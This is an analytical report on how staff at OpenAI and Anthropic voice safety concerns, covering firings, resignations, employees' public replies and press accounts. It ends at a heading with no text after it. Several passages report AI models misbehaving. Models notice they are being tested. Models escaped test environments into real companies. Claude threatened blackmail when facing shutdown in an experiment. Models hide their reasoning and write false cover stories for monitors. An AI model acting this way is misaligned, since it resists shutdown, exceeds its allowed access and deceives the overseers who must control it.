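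Each of the three gave a different explanation for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeatedly denied their allegations.

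Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the work was under way. They said Korbak had made every effort to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni, who had been talking to people at other companies about keeping AI systems monitorable, said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

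The letter also includes admissions that Wang opened an email she shouldn't have seen and that Korbak worked under rules that were still changing, so OpenAI could sincerely believe he broke one. There would have been little reason to invent these details. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not describing its evidence, but without it nobody outside the company can check the claim that the policies were clear. The public record neither establishes retaliation nor rules it out.

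Sayidali and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an earlier case. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. When an employer gives a different reason for a dismissal, it is extremely hard to prove that the objection was the real reason.

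Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, colleagues could reasonably conclude that talking to an outside evaluator had become risky. Korbak and the others said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy two years earlier, but a rule that protects people who file reports may not protect someone like Korbak, who says he was doing his job when he talked to METR.

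Anthropic could face a similar problem. Its RSP provides for outside reviewers who receive risk reports with few or no redactions and may publish concerns about the company's conduct. Anthropic expects to answer their questions, so some employees will have to decide how frank to be. The RSP's anti-retaliation promise covers people who report noncompliance. An employee who tells a reviewer that a risk report is misleading would be safer if a written rule also covered that conversation.

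No comparable dismissal at Anthropic appears to be publicly known. In the nearest case, Jacob Coxon resigned rather than being fired, and a serving colleague publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour. But people who lose their jobs don't always announce it, and those who left before the 2024 changes may have signed agreements that kept them quiet. A company can also punish someone without firing her, for instance by moving her to a worse project or passing her over for promotion, and she might never be sure why.

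## What did Jacob Coxon say when he resigned, and how did serving colleagues answer?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons that evening in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns general abilities from a very large amount of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he probably saw less of the company's safety decisions than someone on a safety team.

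Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on this research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that only the last four months were at Anthropic. The headline of Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) wrongly gave him three years at the company, while *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that some critics said six weeks. Coxon's own figure of four months is the most likely, because former colleagues could easily have exposed a false one.

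Anthropic's staff don't own their shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make him better informed.

### The thread

In his first post, Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and redesigns itself to become more capable.

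Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic were failing in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Coxon gave this reasoning, which is roughly Anthropic's own argument for building the technology, as a reason to leave.

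In his third post, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

He also argued that a private company should not launch the world into the last stage of this race from its Slack, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that he urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

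As Stanciuc points out, Coxon complained that the safety work at both companies is inadequate for the pressure it is under. He did not call the work at either company fake.

### What he saw and what he expected

Coxon had first-hand knowledge of what colleagues had told him and how the models behaved. He told Axios that models recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

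Coxon also said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, and that this can help to justify pushing ahead. He hedged the remark heavily, but it was his most specific comment on how people at Anthropic reason. Anthropic's strategy depends on its rivals being less careful. If staff exaggerate how reckless those rivals are, they will accept more risk than they should, and an engineer who wants to delay a launch will be told that OpenAI would get there first. Coxon had worked at OpenAI, so he could judge his colleagues' view of it from experience. He evidently didn't think their suspicion was baseless, since he also wrote that OpenAI's staff took the stakes less seriously.

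Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in the oversight process. His statement that he had seen no compromises is probably true, because it weakens his case. It is only modest evidence that Anthropic had cut no corners, since a pretraining researcher might not learn of any in four months.

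Read alongside the interview, the line "Neither company is acting responsibly" in Coxon's first post is a judgement on the whole plan, though on its own it sounds like a report of misconduct. He thinks racing to build this technology is irresponsible even if everyone follows the rules. That objection doesn't fit Anthropic's noncompliance procedure. It is unclear whether Coxon argued any of this inside the company before he left.

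### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, according to the post timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

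Hubinger's "here" refers to Coxon's third post, about what people in the industry believe, and not to the first, which called the companies irresponsible. "Trying its best" reads more like a defence against that charge. Coxon also wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger wrote about the next ten years. Hubinger therefore confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction, but not that the company behaves irresponsibly or that the danger will come by 2030.

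His 10% is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure. His chief executive had publicly given a range of 10% to 25%, so the figure is not much of a break with the company's leadership. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

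The sentence about the missing plan gives outsiders better evidence of candour than the percentage does, because admitting this was against Hubinger's interest. He leads the work that would have to produce the plan, so the admission reflects on him, and he made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) notes that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years, and had guessed in a 2022 talk that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) These public warnings had evidently not kept Hubinger from a senior post.

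### Marks and other colleagues

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread and stressed that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that nobody can yet align AI systems reliably, and that existing techniques only push them in a better direction. As a warning, he cited models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked.

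If Marks is right about seniority, Anthropic's executives are the most frightened people at the company, and a junior employee who warned them about extinction would be telling them something they already believed. This differs from the usual picture of a company that ignores danger, in which junior engineers are frightened and the executives don't know about the danger.

But this is one man's impression of his colleagues, and the pattern could have more than one explanation. Senior people may know more about the models. They may also have joined earlier, when Anthropic was small and attracted mainly people who already worried about AI, in which case the pattern would reflect who applied.

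Three more serving employees spoke up under their own names:

- Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported.
- Anna Wang, who came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, wrote that this was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She added that there is not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks from AI that improves itself. She was answering the post that called both companies irresponsible, so she came closer than Hubinger to endorsing that charge, though "sentiment" may refer only to the fear.
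- Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of getting through this alive. He promised that the fear was real and not a marketing trick.

Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really burn their equity once the share sale brought in billions. The question is a little unfair, since destroying his shares would not in itself make anyone safer. Still, Coxon had just made a sacrifice, while Thomas had only said he would be willing to make one.

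### Disagreement and the company's answer

paddo wrote that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong. News accounts from that week quote no Anthropic employee who did, unless Hubinger's "trying its best" counts. This is weak evidence of unanimity. Five named people agreed with at least part of what Coxon wrote, out of several thousand employees. A colleague who thought the whole thread was overwrought had little to gain from saying so under a post that more than 100 million people had seen.

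Huamani reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. The company later told CBS that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a statement paddo dismissed as boilerplate. The statement could be true without answering Coxon, because safeguards that are among the strongest in the industry may still be too weak.

Dario Amodei gave a fuller answer on 12 September, when he argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk, even if it allowed only an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). "We need to slow down," he said in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). paddo reports that he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

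The person with the most authority at Anthropic gave a reasoned reply within five days, and by that standard Coxon's concern was heard. But by then Coxon had resigned and drawn a very large audience, which most employees can't do. We don't know what reply he would have received if he had written the same seven posts in his notebook channel.

Coxon and Amodei also disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement changed nothing. It was too early to say that nothing had changed, since paddo published on the same day as the CNN interview.

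### What staff had already signed

In July, six weeks earlier, Coxon and Amodei had both signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when 533 of the 1,134 worked at Anthropic, more than at any other company. They were somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of Anthropic's fast-growing staff.

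This is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI was common at Anthropic before Coxon resigned, but poor evidence of dissent, because the signatories were petitioning the government, not Anthropic, and several of the company's founders signed too. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee takes little risk by signing a text that her chief executive has also signed. Even so, 267 signatories across all the companies, including at least one at Anthropic, withheld their names. They may have feared their employers or just wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

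Some signatories added personal comments. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom and wrote that the world should take the time to do this right. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager, wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Coxon later made almost the same point to Axios in September. Hadfield was writing about labs in general and did not say he had seen Anthropic give in to that pressure.

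Joe Carlsmith, another signatory, had joined Anthropic, the company Coxon was leaving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. He had spent almost seven years at the foundation, where his work included reports on AI that seeks power and AI that schemes against its developers.

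His post also discusses whether people who worry about AI safety should work at the companies that build AI. Carlsmith joined one to influence what it makes, while Coxon decided to leave the industry. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it hired someone with a long public record of writing about AI catastrophe.

Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself and, to his credit, disclosed that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Readers still can't tell whether the company asked for changes, or whether he wrote more gently because he knew the staff would read the draft.

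### What the agreement is worth

Anthropic employees can evidently say in public, under their own names, that the company's technology may kill everyone. In reply, Hubinger, a research leader, went further and conceded that the company lacks a plan for a problem it was founded to work on, an admission few companies would welcome shortly before selling shares.

But the same thing happened at OpenAI. Jason Wolfe, who works there, answered Hubinger by calling the current pace "frankly terrifying", and paddo counted two OpenAI safety staff who wrote that the labs should slow down. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak and two of his colleagues. Whatever the reason for the firings, dealing with an outside evaluator may have been risky for OpenAI's staff even while they could talk freely about extinction. Open talk about extinction is therefore a poor guide to whether a lab's staff are free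 to deal with outside evaluators.

One reason is that an employee can warn about extinction without accusing anyone in particular. An Anthropic engineer who posted that AI could destroy humanity would be agreeing with Amodei. If the engineer instead posted that the company should not release its next model on Thursday because the monitoring doesn't work, they would be asking identifiable colleagues to admit a mistake and miss a deadline. All five public replies to Coxon were like the first post.

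The replies also influenced one another. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Such a cascade can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right. Zvi Mowshowitz preferred the term "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already thought once others have gone first. His explanation fits Anthropic's staff better, given Hubinger's earlier warnings and the hundreds of signatures in July. But Wang and Thomas posted the day after Hubinger, when speaking up had become much easier, and they might have kept quiet if he had.

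None of this shows that alarm changes decisions, and Marks's account suggests that it often doesn't. He describes the most senior people as the most worried, and says the companies carry on because of money and competitors. More alarm among junior staff would not remove either reason.

### Consequences for those who spoke

No one appears to have reported that Anthropic punished Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Wang or Thomas. Two days after Hubinger's reply, Newton described him as still leading alignment science. But most of the coverage dates from that week, which is too soon to judge. Anthropic would also have looked foolish if it had disciplined people for agreeing with Coxon, because its chief executive then agreed with him on television.

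Coxon lost his unvested shares, and strangers scrutinised his motives. Sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. The planning helps explain why the thread spread so fast, but it does not affect whether Hubinger was right that Anthropic has no plan.

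## What have other former employees said about raising doubts?

Coxon said little about what happens when colleagues at Anthropic disagree. Three other former employees have written about it under their own names. Ivan Vendrov describes some months in 2022 and 2023, when the company was tiny. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, and Shaya Zarkesh left about six months after him. Vendrov and Zarkesh worked there at different times and in different jobs but describe much the same difficulty.

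### Losing arguments in a company of forty

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023. Anthropic had about forty people when Vendrov started. He published the essay in October 2026 and had written very little down during the period it covers. He gives the gist of conversations and changed some details to hide people's identities. He also warns that the essay is one junior employee's experience, not a description of "what Anthropic is like".

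He chose mostly emotional moments, partly because he remembers them clearly and partly because telling them doesn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. As a result, readers learn much more about how disagreement felt to him than about what either side argued.

Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had done. He couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. The recruiter may have meant it as a free choice, but an applicant who isn't sure of that will probably agree.

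At lunch one day, somebody said that everyone was at Anthropic because they were worried about existential risk. One of Vendrov's teammates disagreed, saying that some people had come because they thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Evidently no one rebuked the teammate, though he didn't get much of an answer. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that even when the company had forty people, they did not all share the same motive, and that saying so was a little uncomfortable.

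By November, Vendrov had doubts about his own work. He had expected to help decide how the company would deploy its models for people's benefit, but found that others had already made most of those decisions. Anthropic was pursuing uses such as automated customer support. The revenue from these would help it raise money and train bigger models. He also doubted its main line of alignment research, which aimed to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. He didn't see how this would scale to far more capable systems.

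He then gave himself reasons to set the doubts aside: his colleagues were brilliant, the company was taking an empirical approach, and the leadership was "very responsive to criticism". He also knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much.

Vendrov's remark about the leadership deserves considerable weight because he has become a severe critic of Anthropic and the remark doesn't help his case. It suggests that in late 2022 a junior employee could criticise the leaders and expect an answer. But he lists their responsiveness among his reasons for suppressing his doubts. Knowing that they listened to criticism seems to have made him trust their judgement more and his own less.

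In mid-December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He instinctively felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he found his colleagues' arguments very persuasive. "I can't win any of the arguments," he writes. He decided he needed to work harder, argue better and find stronger evidence.

By the report's three tests, Vendrov had raised his concerns and colleagues had answered them, though he doesn't make clear how much authority those colleagues had. Nothing changed, but that doesn't prove a fault, because he may have been wrong. He was new and, by his own account, arguing from instinct. Still, he had reason for at least one of his doubts, which was whether the company's existing approach to alignment would scale. Almost four years later, Hubinger conceded that the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, though this doesn't show that Vendrov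 had a better idea in 2022.

Vendrov also told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work more hours, so he could do what the organisation needed and then work on what he cared about. Vendrov wrote in his journal, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like." The journal entries are the most reliable part of the essay because he wrote them at the time.

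The manager may have meant well, since he was in effect giving Vendrov permission to pursue his own ideas. But his advice addressed how Vendrov spent his time, not whether the company had chosen the wrong priorities. It also made disagreeing harder for Vendrov, who would have to develop his alternative in the evenings while colleagues worked on the official plan during the day.

Some of his worries would have been hard to turn into an argument. One night at 2 a.m. he lay awake thinking that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat", because companies and governments want cautious, obedient workers. He wrote in his journal, "I don't know why this is bad but it is." That night he talked about it with a man he had messaged on Twitter but never met. A colleague who asked for evidence would have had little use for the thought in that form,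 but it might have become a serious objection if somebody had helped him develop it.

Leaders criticised the company's habits in front of everyone. After Anthropic surprised its staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder posted on Slack that it had made him uncomfortable. He wrote that they weren't there to get rich and eat caviar, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. A new employee could learn from this that open criticism was normal, though objecting to a dinner is much easier than objecting to a strategy.

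Vendrov published a companion essay on the same day, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), which offers more interpretation than recollection. He argues that Anthropic is built to accumulate power, provided it still looks like "the good guys", or at least no worse than Sam Altman. He means that its staff want to look good to themselves, to one another, to thinkers they admire and to history, not that they are trying to fool the public. He concedes that many of them sincerely pursue the good and that the company has made serious sacrifices, but he thinks a large organisation can't coordinate around anything as complicated as the actual good.

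This is difficult to test, because a company that behaves well to protect its self-image will mostly do the same things as one that simply behaves well. The two would differ when the right decision looks bad or when nobody will hear about it, and a documented case of that kind would be more useful than the theory. Vendrov knows more about his own motives, and he writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him at Anthropic. If so, no reporting channel could have removed the reasons he had trouble pressing his objections.

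### Sharma's letter and its footnote

Many more people read Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, although it contains much less about disagreement. Sharma joined in August 2023, according to American Bazaar, and led the safeguards research team, which develops protections against AI misuse. He posted the letter on X on 9 February 2026, his last day. Within a week he reprinted it in *Why I Left Anthropic*, under the name mrinank.

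Sharma wrote in the letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in society at large, and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He did not identify the pressures or say whether Anthropic had given in to them. American Bazaar took him to be insinuating that Anthropic's practice differs from its public statements, which is more than he said, since a company can face pressure every day and mostly resist it. He made the same complaint about himself and the rest of society, and he praised his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions.

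In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". That is fair, but Sharma gave part of the reason in a footnote to the sentence about pressure. He wrote that he had covered the subject more fully in two documents, which he would have liked to share but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements. One was about planning for uncertain and dangerous situations, and the other was called *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*.

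The footnote is more informative than the letter's famous line that "the world is in peril". It is good evidence that a team leader put his concerns in writing while he still worked at Anthropic, and the title about accountability suggests that he thought the company needed stronger internal transparency and accountability. He also wrote that he was especially proud of his recent efforts to help the company live its values through "internal transparency mechanisms". Some of what he wanted may therefore have been put into practice, but he didn't describe the mechanisms or mention how the leaders responded.

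Sharma's case also shows that, even with Anthropic's limits on non-disparagement terms, confidentiality can still restrict what former employees disclose. He could say publicly that the pressures existed, but his duty of confidentiality kept him from publishing his detailed account of them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for that, since a paper on planning for high-risk situations could well contain sensitive material. It could clear up much of the uncertainty by releasing a redacted version of the paper on accountability.

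It counts in Anthropic's favour that, although it sells a chatbot, it let Sharma finish and publish a study of the harm chatbots can do. American Bazaar reported that the study, published a week before he left, examined how chatbots can distort users' perception of reality. It found that severe cases were rare but that thousands of potentially distorting interactions happen every day. This appears to be the work Sharma described as his final project at Anthropic, which was to understand how AI assistants could "distort our humanity". At OpenAI, the economist Tom Cunningham reportedly left in 2025 frustrated that the company had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Both cases concern employees' freedom to publish such research, but one study and one complaint aren't enough to rank the two companies.

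Sharma's reasons for leaving were only partly about Anthropic. He wrote about a series of connected crises and hoped to study poetry. Landymore, who thinks such letters often advertise the writer's next venture, found little sign of that in Sharma's. Sharma resigned in the same month that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, but his letter doesn't connect the two events.

Adi Baradwaj alleged in July 2026 that Anthropic had lowered its safeguards for large contracts, but the allegation is unsupported.

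### The case for staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh gave the fullest explanation of why doubts might not take hold at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research, training models by trial and error to operate computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

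Zarkesh begins with a belief he still considers sincere, that the world is safer if the people who build very advanced AI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Someone who thinks Anthropic fits that description better than its competitors has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. A proposal that might make Anthropic lose its lead then seems bad for the world as well as for the company, and a compromise on safety that protects the lead becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind.

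The belief also depends on the competitors being worse. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic would have much less reason to race against it. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because thinking well of them weakens the case for its own speed.

He thinks the incentive affects individuals too. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and they will have trouble noticing this bias if their intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it. Zarkesh wrote that he did not fully appreciate his own "motivated reasoning" until he left, even though he had already been questioning Anthropic's effect on the world.

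That admission is the most convincing part of the letter, because it reflects badly on him and describes his own thinking. It also means an outsider could have learned very little from his silence on a subject while he worked there.

### How good is his evidence?

Zarkesh supports the argument with a short history of Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful). Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance. Eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

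According to Vendrov, Anthropic was already seeking revenue to train bigger models in November 2022, almost two years before Zarkesh arrived, so Zarkesh's knowledge of the first debate probably comes largely from other people. He was better placed to observe the last stage, when he worked on research infrastructure.

Zarkesh also names two policies that he thinks Anthropic abandoned because of competition. One is the commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The other is a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store what business customers send to its models. Anthropic then reversed that decision. Stored records can help a company investigate misuse, which is presumably why he counts the reversal as a loss for safety. Both changes are public, so readers can check them, but they reveal little about what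 employees said in the meetings where Anthropic decided on them.

Either biased reasoning or an honest response to a race that was getting harder would produce a history like this, in which each step allowed more speed than the last. Anthropic gives the second kind of explanation, that careful developers lose influence if they fall behind. Zarkesh agrees that a strong competitive position has real value. To tell the two explanations apart, it would help to know whether anyone at Anthropic had said in advance what would make the company slow down, and whether the company kept to it.

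Zarkesh also describes some decisions that don't fit his argument well. He credits Anthropic with giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Two of these could make it fall behind its rivals, so the bar he describes can't be impossibly high. He also praises its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to inform the public about the risks. He says he is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

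His reasoning about bias also applies to people who leave, because someone who has quit a valuable job has reasons to conclude that he was right to go. He had hundreds of conversations over much of the next three months with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and these made him surer of his decision, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Employees of competing labs would naturally encourage him to think better of their employers.

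A convenient belief can still be true. According to the same summary, Zarkesh acknowledges that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, which had seemed to him careless about some risks. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. OpenAI might deserve a good deal of suspicion, but less than people at Anthropic feel.

His main example of the problem began in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text. AI labs normally guard such figures closely, but OpenAI hoped that companies could use them to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" and felt that Amodei had treated it dismissively. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), another Chinese account of the letter, reports that Amodei gave OpenAI's move one sentence in an essay of more than 4,000 words on the same subject.

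This is weak evidence of hostility. The sentence was a compliment, and Zarkesh warns that these figures are only a very rough guide to the harm a model could do. He also suspects that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would suit the company. Amodei could have shared those reservations without thinking badly of anyone.

Press accounts have made the letter sound harsher than it is. 新智元 reported that Anthropic had an unspoken rule that people must think as badly as possible of rivals, but in the letter Zarkesh wrote only that he "worried" about an incentive.

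*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. No current employee appears to have responded to it publicly either, though several had responded to Coxon. This may be partly because Zarkesh had a smaller audience and only a few days have passed, but his letter was also more awkward to endorse. Employees could agree with Coxon that AI is dangerous and still think well of Anthropic, whereas agreeing with Zarkesh would mean conceding that they and their colleagues might be deceiving themselves.

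### Why more evidence of danger may not help

People at Anthropic could voice doubts in all three periods. Vendrov argued with his colleagues, Sharma wrote internal documents, and Zarkesh was already calling the culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. Yegge used the same phrase more admiringly. Changing the shared reasoning was harder. Vendrov couldn't change it because his colleagues argued better than he did, and Zarkesh was slow to try because he largely agreed with it.

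The reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy may be part of why it is hard to persuade colleagues that the strategy is wrong. Suppose an engineer shows that the next model will be far more dangerous than anyone had thought. A colleague who accepts the strategy can agree and conclude that it is now even more important for a careful company to build it first. If Vendrov disagreed with the strategy as a whole, his plan to find stronger evidence might have failed for this reason. An engineer who reports a broken filter doesn't have this problem, because her colleagues can fix it without changing the strategy.

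The strategy assumes that the competitors are less careful, so evidence about them could change the conclusion. People inside Anthropic see little of that evidence firsthand. Coxon had seen some, and his view of OpenAI was mixed. Like Coxon, Zarkesh came to think that Anthropic distrusted OpenAI too much. Zarkesh wrote more than two months after Coxon's interview, so the two views aren't entirely independent, but he had known Anthropic for much longer.

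Zarkesh therefore urges his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry. Secrecy makes that harder. After his late-night conversations with outsiders, Vendrov considered reporting one of them to Anthropic's security team, and reviewed what he had said to make sure none of it was confidential.

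## What do reporters' sources, leaked messages and court records add?

Vendrov and Zarkesh had left Anthropic when they published, and Sharma posted his letter on his last day. Current employees have more to lose, and much of what they say about the company reaches the public through reporters, often anonymously. Memos that Dario Amodei wrote only for his staff have also become public through a leak and a court case.

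### Journalists with access

Anthropic sometimes lets journalists inside the company. Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled Anthropic and Claude in The New Yorker in February 2026. Kelsey Piper also reported from inside the company, and Mowshowitz discusses her account in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

In a well-known safety experiment, researchers gave Claude access to the emails of a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told Lewis-Kraus that the point of the experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team wanted results visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about the risk.

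Some venture capitalists accuse Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it, so this admission was against the company's interest and is probably true. The admission doesn't make the result false, but researchers who want a vivid example will look for a set-up that produces one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Live in the Future called the profile the best of 2026 on AI, but complained that Lewis-Kraus buried the most alarming findings under 6,000 words about tungsten cubes and a vending machine. He did publish those findings, so his access doesn't seem to have stopped him from reporting them.

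Journalists with access may also keep meeting the same people. The leader of the societal impacts team told Time that the company might be speaking out of both sides of its mouth, and *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* is about the same team. People who study harm for a living will probably talk about it more readily than people who train or sell models, so these two articles don't show how the rest of the company talks.

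### The fear that executives will choose profit

Anonymous sources have been harsher about the leadership. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

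The sources said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

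Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Several also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. That seems to contradict Marks, who wrote in September that the most senior people at AI companies are the most worried.

Both could be right. Mills doesn't say which company's executives these employees meant, so the complaint may be mostly about OpenAI. An executive could also put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25% and still underestimate a particular model, having not read the test results that alarmed a researcher.

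The two dozen sources are spread across two companies and people outside them. If half worked at Anthropic, they would be about one in 400 of its employees. They may well be the right people to ask, since few people know much about unreleased models. But the claim that "many" colleagues agree with them is their own estimate.

Anthropic gave Mills a more substantive answer than companies usually do. A spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that Anthropic may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Zarkesh, who had no reason to flatter his former employer, also credits it with delaying a pretraining run, probably the same one. The delay suggests that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, but it isn't evidence against the charge that executives are out of touch.

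Mills describes active debates inside the companies, so by her account employees are raising their concerns. Her sources doubt whether those concerns will change a decision once a lot of money depends on it. That is a prediction, and Mills doesn't report a case in which Anthropic's executives released a model despite a specific objection from these sources.

### Beliefs that staff treat as obvious

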